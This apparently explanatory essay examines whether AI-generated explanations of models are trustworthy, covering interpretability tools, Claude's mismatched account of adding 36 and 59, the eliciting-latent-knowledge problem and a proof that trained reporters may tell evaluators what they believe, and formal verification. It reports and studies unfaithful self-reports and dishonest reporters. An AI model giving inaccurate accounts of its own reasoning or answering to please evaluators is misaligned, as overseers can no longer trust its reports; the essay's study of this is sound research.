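# Can Explanations Written by AI Models Be Trusted Like Explanations That Have Been Checked?

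## What it means to trust or verify an explanation of a model

An explanation of an AI model describes why the model produced an output or what its internal states contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, traces the idea back to MYCIN, a rule-based medical program of the 1970s that came with its own "Explanation system". Such a program can display the rule it has just executed. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such rule to display, because training produces a large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. They will still write an explanation of any answer on request, and researchers have trained some models to describe the internal states of others in plain English. How far to trust these explanations depends on what they claim and on what someone has done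 to check those claims.

### Looking inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one further token at a time. The tokens pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, and that list is an activation. Two components revise it at every layer: attention modules bring in information from other tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform what is already there. Each adds its result to the running list, so that with $h_\ell$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for its value after the attention step,

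$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The numbers have no labels, and a single position in the list usually doesn't stand for a single concept, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, and they use the same few tools throughout the field to find and test them.

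A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict one fact from the activations of a target model (the model they want to explain). *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, gives the example of testing whether the first layer of a translation model carries the information that the input is in French. The researcher feeds that layer's activations to a probe and compares the probe's predictions with the ground truth (the independently known correct answers).

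A sparse autoencoder expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and researchers name it by reading the texts on which it is most active. The name is a short explanation of the feature, and it can be wrong.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether the output moves towards the concept the direction is supposed to represent. If it does, this shows that adding the direction influences the output, but Barez and colleagues warn that the intervention may work through side effects and leave the model's normal mechanism unexplained.

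In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. Steering and patching are both interventions, deliberate changes made to see whether the output changes in response. Patching is also a standard way to find a circuit, the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task.

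### Where explanations come from

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the text can shape the answer, but doesn't always. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes two cases in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, researchers found that features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active inside the model. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.

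A self-explanation in the narrower sense is one the model gives after its answer, when a user asks how it got there, so the explanation cannot have contributed to the answer. The model produces it in a further computation, which may draw on traces of the earlier one or may simply yield what a person would write in that situation. Self-explanations are attractive because anyone who can chat with the model can ask for one, without access to its internals.

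Learned explainers that read another model's activations take more work. In LatentQA, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey, researchers give the target model an instruction, such as to reply with a touch of "triumphant hubris", and save an activation from that moment. They then train a second model to answer questions about the saved activation, such as how the assistant will phrase its reply. An off-the-shelf language model writes both the instructions and the training answers, so the answers record what the instruction implied, which is only a reasonable guess at what the activation contains. A natural language autoencoder is meant to address this problem by having another model rebuild the activation from the description. Such explainers usually start out as copies of the target, which makes it less clear whether a model is explaining itself or another model.

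### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplies the standard terms for judging these explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce plausible ones, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Researchers call a generated explanation a confabulation when it is fluent but wrong about the model.

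Jacovi and Goldberg worry about the practical consequences of confusing a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, worse than having none, because it removes the judge's reason to look further.

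Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out the most natural test of faithfulness, which is asking people whether the explanation is good. People who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Better performance by users doesn't prove faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, and their decisions will improve, although by design the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg add that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, that claim needs testing like any other.

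They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read loses information, so it will disagree with the model on some input. If one such counterexample were enough to reject a method, every method would fail, and the test would tell us nothing about which methods are better. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. They left the field to work out how to measure this, and the challenge remains. Barez and colleagues complain in 2026 that researchers give more attention to how understandable their methods' outputs are than to whether those outputs match the mechanism.

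### In the input, represented, or used

Part of the difficulty is that one sentence of explanation can combine claims of quite different strength. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. Researchers at Anthropic described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku: a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one further symptom to ask about, and it answered "visual disturbances". Someone might explain this answer by saying that the woman's high blood pressure led the model to suspect preeclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy), so it asked about her vision.

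The statement that her blood pressure was high is a claim about the input, so anyone can check it by reading the prompt. Claims of this kind are also the easiest for an explainer to get right. Barez and colleagues point out that a model trained to describe activations in words may in effect reconstruct the original prompt and then infer a sensible explanation from it. In that case, we learn nothing from its correct statements beyond what the prompt already contained.

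Preeclampsia is different because the word doesn't appear in the prompt. Claiming that the model suspected it means claiming that the model represented it, and checking that requires looking at activations. Lindsey and colleagues found active features that, in other contexts, respond to the word itself and to discussions of the condition. Probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, are also commonly used to test such claims. They need a control because a flexible enough classifier can learn almost anything. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's accuracy came from its own flexibility rather than from what the model represents.

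Even a clean result would not establish the explanation's last claim, that the model asked about vision because of the suspected diagnosis. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes in passing, as a long-accepted point, that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model makes causal use of it. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Researchers can still easily mistake availability for use, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, collects examples of them taking good probe accuracy as a sign of several quite different things. *Representation in large language models* sets an intermediate condition, that the system be able to exploit the information, but a system could meet it without having used the information on this occasion.

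To show that a model uses a feature, someone has to intervene on it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that had been its other candidate diagnosis. This supports the causal claim in our imagined explanation. They also found that the pregnancy contributed more to the suspicion than the blood pressure did, so an explanation that cites only the blood pressure is accurate but only partially faithful, because it omits the largest factor.

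Interventions have an awkward asymmetry. One version, amnesic probing, deletes whatever a probe was reading by removing the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

If deleting information from a model makes its behaviour worse, the model was probably using that information, provided the deletion did not damage anything else. If nothing changes, the model may still have been using it, because it can hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route. Swapping the information is a stronger test than deleting it, because a swap predicts a specific new output. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude represents Texas, which the prompt never mentions. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento,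 which damage to the model alone would be unlikely to produce. They also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so the explanation that Claude goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin is true but incomplete.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also compared a model's own account of how it added two numbers with a trace of its internals. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. There was no room for a chain of thought, so any addition had to happen in the activations.

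To trace how the model added 36 and 59, they built a replacement model, which substitutes 30 million features, roughly like those of a sparse autoencoder, for the MLPs. They then graphed how these features influenced one another and the answer. The graph showed two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum: features for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computed only the last digit. In it, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 acted like an entry in a memorized table and led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

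Then they asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace of the original answer contained the parallel paths.

The reply only partly matches the trace. Its step with 6 and 9 corresponds to the last-digit path, but the trace shows no carrying or separate sum of the tens. The model used a rough estimate instead, which the reply doesn't mention. Because the reply's arithmetic is correct, reading it carefully would not reveal the mismatch. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch likely arises because the model learned to explain sums by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" directly, with no such text to copy.

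The graph describes the replacement model, and the researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses about the real one. The last-digit path has the best support. The feature for 6 plus 9 also fires on citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model in effect adds 36 to 1959 to predict the year of volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the table entry would require. Interventions on plain sums have also separated the two paths. The evidence against the carried 1 is weaker because it rests on the absence of that step from a simplified graph, and the researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. I think a hidden carry is unlikely, but nobody has ruled one out.

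Researchers have found other methods in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, somewhat like turning the hands of a clock. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and intervening on these groups changed the chosen digit of the answer. Claude's schoolbook sentence might be more accurate for a model of this last kind. Since the same sentence could be faithful for one model and unfaithful for another, reading it is not enough to determine whether it is faithful.

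### Trusting a source and trusting a check

A user who accepts Claude's account of the sum is trusting a source, which can be reasonable if, for example, Claude has reported accurately on similar questions. A researcher who accepts the two-path account because swapping a feature changed the predicted year as expected is trusting a check. The result of that check depended on the model and could have contradicted the claim. It did not depend on who proposed the explanation, or why.

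*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts four criteria for a genuine report of an internal state, two of which matter most for deciding whether to trust a model's explanations. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that a change in the state would have changed the report. (The other two require that the state influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written, and that the report draw on a representation of the state itself.) A model that describes every sum as schoolbook addition would be accurate whenever it happened to add that way, but its reports would never be grounded, because it would give the same description however it added. Checking a single statement can establish that it is accurate, but relying on the same explainer's unchecked statements also requires that its reports be grounded.

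Some checks are also much stronger than others. For models' reports about themselves, Barez and colleagues recommend using interventions, comparing the reports with the results of other interpretability methods, rephrasing the question to see whether the explanation stays the same, and testing whether the model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy. Rephrasing can expose an explainer that makes up a new explanation each time, but a model that had learned the schoolbook explanation well would presumably repeat it under any wording and pass. The other three checks need evidence from outside the explainer's text. The survey concludes that self-reports are relatively weak evidence, useful for suggesting hypotheses and deciding where to look, but unable to establish that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent.

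An explanation is verified when someone has checked its claims against the model by a procedure that does not rely on the explainer's word. Each claim has to be checked separately. For example, a probe can verify that a model represents a diagnosis without verifying that the model used it, even if the explanation makes both claims in the same sentence. Verification also covers only the range of inputs that were checked. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, set a demanding standard. They require verification of both the algorithm and the circuit that implements it, with edge cases accounted for and no known failure modes. They report meeting that standard for a transformer that adds whole numbers, though machine-checked proofs can be stricter still. The trace of 36 + 59 in Claude falls far short of this standard but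 is still much better evidence than Claude's own reply.

Checks can fail too. Barez and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialized network to any causal account a researcher proposes. But other people can repeat a check, vary it and look for its flaws without believing the explainer. Checking is slow, however. Anthropic estimated that it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. Learned explainers produce descriptions far faster than that, so in practice people will check a sample and take the rest on trust. How much trust the rest deserves depends on how closely the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones.

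## What theory says about learned explanations

Anyone who checks a sample of a learned explainer's output and trusts the rest assumes that an explainer which is right where people can check it will also be right where they can't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, describes how that assumption could fail even if every checked answer is correct. The problem it addresses, usually shortened to ELK, is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things its trainers cannot see.

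### Two ways to pass the same training

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of cameras and machinery. Its main component is a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions that lead to footage people approve of. But people would also approve of the footage if the actions swapped the diamond for a good fake or put a false picture in front of the camera.

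The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the footage correctly in such a case. The owners want access to that information, so they add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter is a learned explainer, and the predictor is its target model. The owners train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope its answers will still be correct on harder scenes.

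Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. A direct translator works out the human's variables from the predictor's. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator can search the points for the diamond. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

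When people understand a scene, they believe what actually happened, so the two reporters give identical answers and have identical training loss (the error that training tries to reduce). The data therefore give no reason to prefer either. But if a thief fools the camera in a way no person would notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If the human labels contain mistakes, the simulator fits the training data better than the translator does, because it reproduces those mistakes.

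One proposed fix is to improve the labels by having a trusted person operate the building, think up a way to fool other people, and then label the scene with what really happened. A reporter that simulates an onlooker will get some of these training questions wrong. But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a better-informed human, one who considers every trick the operator might have thought of. This reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss a theft that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

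Another fix is to penalise complicated reporters. This ought to favour the translator, which needs only a sort of dictionary, over the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But only the dictionary grows with the predictor, so for a large enough predictor the simulator is the simpler of the two. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, for example, the dictionary entry for "a person is in the room" could be very long.

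Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about two other approaches. One was to penalise computation time, since a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. The other was to check whether answers to many related questions are consistent. They found possible counterexamples to both, but thought their argument against consistency checks was far from conclusive. They rejected any strategy for which they could describe one plausible failure, however unlikely, so we can't infer from their argument how often real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that a solution exists that covers even the worst case.

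### A proof about training on behaviour alone

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this informal argument into a theorem. They distinguish a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which reports what the system itself considers most probable. If the system has observed $o$ and someone asks it for the value of $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest when

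$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every alternative }\hat y,$$

where $\Pr_A$ stands for the system's own probabilities. Trainers can't reward honesty directly because they can't see these probabilities. They can only reward answers that their evaluation procedure judges to be correct.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, any system that performs optimally will be dishonest, giving the answers the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, they conclude only that a training method that doesn't favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. Their example is a model trained to say whether code is correct. Even if an engineer labels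 every training example correctly, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict, and the difference will appear only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

The word "may" is needed because real training methods favour some solutions over others, such as simpler ones, and this could make honesty more or less likely. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but leaves open methods that also use the system's internals. It also assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues thought that much of the difficulty might come from mismatches between the two, so dropping the assumption is unlikely to make the problem easier.

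Explainers that describe a model's internals have a similar problem, since an explainer trained on people's guesses about a model may learn only to predict those guesses. But these explainers have one advantage over the diamond's reporter, because researchers can intervene on the target model and use the outcomes as training labels. These labels come from the target model rather than from human opinion, so the simulator no longer has an advantage on questions that experiments can settle.

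### When several explanations pass every test

Experiments don't always settle on a single explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would single out one value for it, and explanations of neural networks often fail this condition. A toy network is enough to see why. It takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and is meant to answer 1 when exactly one of them is on. It has two hidden neurons,

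$$u=\max(0,\,a+b),\qquad v=\max(0,\,a+b-1),$$

and it answers 1 whenever $u-2v$ is greater than one half.

One researcher might describe $u$ as detecting that at least one input is on, and $v$ as detecting that both are and vetoing the answer. Another might say that $u$ counts the inputs that are on and $v$ triggers a subtraction of two when the count reaches two. Both accounts predict the network's answer for every input. Copying hidden values from one input's run into another's can produce six combinations of $u$ and $v$, and both accounts also predict the network's answer for all six. Telling them apart requires looking at the number $u-2v$ itself. When both inputs are on, changing $u$ from 2 to 1 moves that number from 0 to −1, as the counting account implies, although the answer stays the same.

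The circuit can be ambiguous too. Suppose the network has a spare copy of each neuron and adds up the contributions of all four. Of the 16 subsets of these neurons, seven give the right answer on every input, and four of the seven contain only two neurons. Each of those four can be described in either of the two ways above.

Exhaustive searches of small trained networks have found that many circuits reproduce the same behaviour and that many interpretations fit a single circuit. Starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for activations that match it doesn't remove this ambiguity. Several algorithms may fit, and one algorithm may fit in several places, or even in an untrained network, as controls with random networks can reveal.

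If several explanations predict the model equally well, it seems harmless for a user to pick the most convenient one, as long as they all agree about the results of everything the user intends to do. In the toy network, any of the two-neuron circuits will do for predicting answers. But someone who deleted one of those circuits to remove the ability would find that the spare copies still gave the right answers. The deleted neurons were sufficient to produce those answers, but the network didn't need them. The two reporters in the diamond example also predict equally well on every question in training, yet choosing the wrong one could lose the diamond.

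### What feature attributions can and cannot tell a user

Before explainers wrote in English, most explanations of individual predictions were lists of numbers. A feature attribution method gives each input feature, such as an applicant's income, a score for its contribution to the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, are well regarded partly because they provably satisfy certain mathematical properties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these properties together make the scores unusable for some of the questions people most often try to answer with them.

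Both methods compare the model's output with its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. A method is complete if the scores account for the whole difference. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline distribution $\mu$, that means

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X).$$

A feature-attribution method is linear if, for every model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the same score it would give if that feature's function were the whole model.

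A lender's model might depend only on income, giving an applicant a 0.2 chance of approval at the baseline income of zero and a 0.6 chance at 50,000 dollars. Completeness and linearity then require the score for income to be 0.4. A second model could give the same chances at those two incomes but differ at others, so that a small raise from 50,000 dollars improves the applicant's chances under one model and reduces them under the other. Income gets a score of 0.4 in both models, so the applicant can't learn from the score whether a raise would help.

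The general theorem works in the same way. A user has two hypotheses about how the model responds to a feature near a given input, and chooses between them using only the attribution. Call the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true the specificity, and the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true the sensitivity. For every complete and linear method and every rule for reading its scores,

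$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets one half for each, which is already as good as the bound allows.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as it does when the baseline is a black image or a row of zeros. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any specified way inside the neighbourhood and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Moderate-sized neural networks meet this second condition. The theorem is stated for continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for discrete inputs with enough distinct values.

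The guarantee covers every model in the class, and trained networks may not resemble the awkward cases the proof constructs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten trained networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for a family of very simple curves, where the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

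The theorem does not cover several cases. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. For very small changes to a feature, the gradient (the slope of the output at that point) gives a reliable answer where SHAP may not. A user with a specific question can also change the feature, run the model many times and see the results. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this brute-force approach can outperform more complicated methods.

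Later work has found problems even in simple settings. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof about rankings of features that carry overlapping information. Two equally good models may rely on such features in opposite orders, so no ranking can be faithful to each model and stay the same across both unless it leaves those features unranked.

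These theorems don't apply directly to explanations in words, which are neither complete nor linear in this sense. But they show the risk of relying on a reassuring property that has little to do with the user's question. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up, and people took this as evidence that the scores could be used to identify which changes to the input would matter. Relying on reconstruction scores would be a similar mistake, because a separate proof shows that they can't certify the text from which an activation was rebuilt.

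### How hard it is to find a circuit

Running the model repeatedly is practical for answering a question about one feature. It is much less practical for finding which of a network's neurons carry out a task, because each extra neuron doubles the number of possible subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a cleverer method could avoid searching through these subsets. They studied MLPs, which can be whole networks or parts of a language model.

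One of their problems is to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that gives the same output as the full network when it runs on its own. For a known input, this problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is still hard when the search is restricted to shallow networks. It is also still hard when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size, under any of the five definitions of approximation they considered.

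Checking a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is fast, even though finding one may be very slow. A researcher given a proposed circuit can therefore verify it by counting its neurons, running it on the input and comparing the outputs, even if it came from a learned explainer that nobody has reason to trust.

This advantage disappears when the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem then belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. Even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult in general, because nobody can run all the inputs. They suggest that this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set are often unfaithful on other inputs.

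Some weaker requests are easy to meet, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. One can start with the whole network and delete neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last deletion still reproduces the output and needs the last neuron deleted, though it may also contain any number of useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automated method for finding circuits also removes components one at a time, so it is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find the smallest ones. It is also easy to find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, but that doesn't by itself show that the network uses them.

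These are all worst-case results, and trained networks could have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a standard logic problem must take to solve, but this changes little here. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists several hardness results that depended on the hypothesis. The NP-completeness of circuit finding does not depend on it. The results for shallow networks rest on a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. The hypothesis would have implied a strong form of this assumption, as Demaine (2014) explains in *Lecture 14*, but the assumption can be true even though the hypothesis is false. Szeider (2026) also calculates, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the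 new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models simple enough to understand directly, instead of relying on explanations of black boxes. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model. Nobody would then need the original, and the model would have been interpretable to begin with. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

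Rudin is writing about explanations that consist of a second model imitating the first. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS, found that it depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation can use race to imitate a program that doesn't. Even if the two models' outputs agreed almost perfectly, they might be using different information. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

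Rudin's argument is strong against explanations that imitate a whole model, but many explanations claim much less. "Claude represented Texas on the way to answering Austin" can be entirely true without imitating Claude. Leaving things out makes an explanation incomplete, but not necessarily wrong. Rudin's step from "not the whole model" to "wrong somewhere" works only if the explanation is supposed to give an output for every input, as a second model does.

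Rudin's point about 90% agreement also depends, explicitly, on the user being unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. If someone can check the claim that matters, the explainer's other mistakes are no reason to reject it. So the argument applies fully to a learned explainer whose statements nobody checks, but much less to a single statement that has passed a suitable test.

Rudin's further objection, that a true explanation may leave out too much to be useful, is harder for partial claims to avoid. For example, a heat map can show which parts of an image a classifier used, but the map for the label "Siberian husky" is nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither explains why the classifier favored one label over the other. Similarly, a defendant usually wants to know that nothing improper affected a program's decision, not just one true fact about how the program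 reached it. That is a claim about everything in the model, and Adolfi and colleagues found that claims of this form are also hard to check. In general, it is intractable to confirm that no small group of neurons within a larger suspect set affects a given output. The check is feasible only when the suspect set is small.

For decisions like those COMPAS informs, Rudin offers a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes. It predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and anyone can confirm that race is not in its rules. Rudin's evidence that simple models match complex ones comes mostly from data like this, in tables with meaningful columns, and Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define in areas such as computer vision. Nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does. But a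 court that could use the three rules has little reason to accept a language model's verdict and explanation, even if someone has checked parts of the explanation.

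## Explanations checked by mathematical proof

Three rules are short enough to check by reading. A mathematical proof can give similar assurance about things far too complicated to check by reading. A computer can check each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust its author.

### A theorem written by a model

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The space $\ell^2$ consists of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. A bounded linear operator on $\ell^2$ turns each list into another without stretching any of them by more than a fixed factor. In a finite-dimensional space, such an operator always maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on $\ell^2$ maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero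 subspace and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the Lean version has no gaps and uses only the three standard axioms. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), from the independent website Go Check Yourself, describes repeating the check by rebuilding the proof from its source files and running it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. Their result does not depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on whether the model was trying to deceive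 its readers.

People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. Anthropic acknowledges that no machine compares the Lean statement with the one in the paper. Go Check Yourself therefore expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, which include $\ell^2$. This matters because mathematicians have had counterexamples in the more general Banach spaces since the 1980s. The site also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed. The theorem is false without that requirement, and Lean rejected the proof.

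A Lean proof can differ from the written proof it is meant to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. They show that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem is still true, but nobody has checked the argument that people will read. In Claude's case the known differences are small, such as a factor of two that appears in a final estimate in the Lean version but not in the paper's.

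None of these checks shows how the model found the operator. According to the paper, on 5 November an internal research model read a construction that OpenAI had used for a related but more modest problem, and on 14 November it obtained the proof. OpenAI's construction keeps its blocks separate, while Claude's joins copies of the same block with small perturbations. The paper credits OpenAI's work, and that influence is plausible, but Lean would have accepted the same proof if Claude had found it by blind trial and error. Anthropic published, in an appendix separate from the paper, Claude's explanation of how it reached an earlier result in number theory. The appendix is a self-explanation, like Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, and readers can verify the theorem without believing the appendix.

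A proof can support an explanation of a model only if the theorem is about that model. Such theorems are possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function.

### Features that settle a prediction

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features that fixes a model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. Let $f$ be the model, $v$ the input and $S$ a set of features. The set is sufficient for the prediction $f(v)$ if

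$$\forall x:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i\in S} x_i = v_i\Big)\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(v).$$

It is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and would stop being sufficient if it lost any of its features.

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with a high income, and also anyone who has both a guarantor and a clean payment record. An applicant has all three. If we fix the high income, the model approves all four combinations of the other two features, so income alone is an abductive explanation. Neither the guarantor nor the clean record is enough alone, because the model rejects low-income applicants who have only one of them. Together they ensure approval at any income, so they form a second abductive explanation. Income and the guarantor together are also sufficient, but not minimal, because income is enough without the guarantor.

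To find one of these explanations, a program can start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time. At each step, a solver checks whether any input with the same values for the remaining features would get a different prediction. It either finds such an input or proves that none exists, in which case the feature can be dropped. The order affects the result. Dropping income first leaves the guarantor and the record, while dropping the guarantor first leaves income. This takes only one check per feature, but each check can be very hard for a large network.

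Anchors, a popular heuristic method, produces similar explanations without the proof. It looks for a rule under which the prediction stays the same in a large enough share of sampled cases, such as 95%. If a rule leaves five yes-or-no features free, it covers 32 combinations. If the model changes its answer on one of them, and all are equally likely, the prediction still stays the same 96.9% of the time. Anchors would therefore tend to accept the rule, even though it is wrong for anyone whose case is the exception. An exact method would reject the rule and show the exception.

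SHAP can go wrong more seriously. Suppose a lender charges all existing customers 5%, while new customers pay 4% with a guarantor and 8% without one. If the four kinds of customer are equally common, the average rate is 5.5%. For an existing customer with a guarantor, the only abductive explanation of the 5% rate is that they are an existing customer, since that fixes the rate and having a guarantor doesn't.

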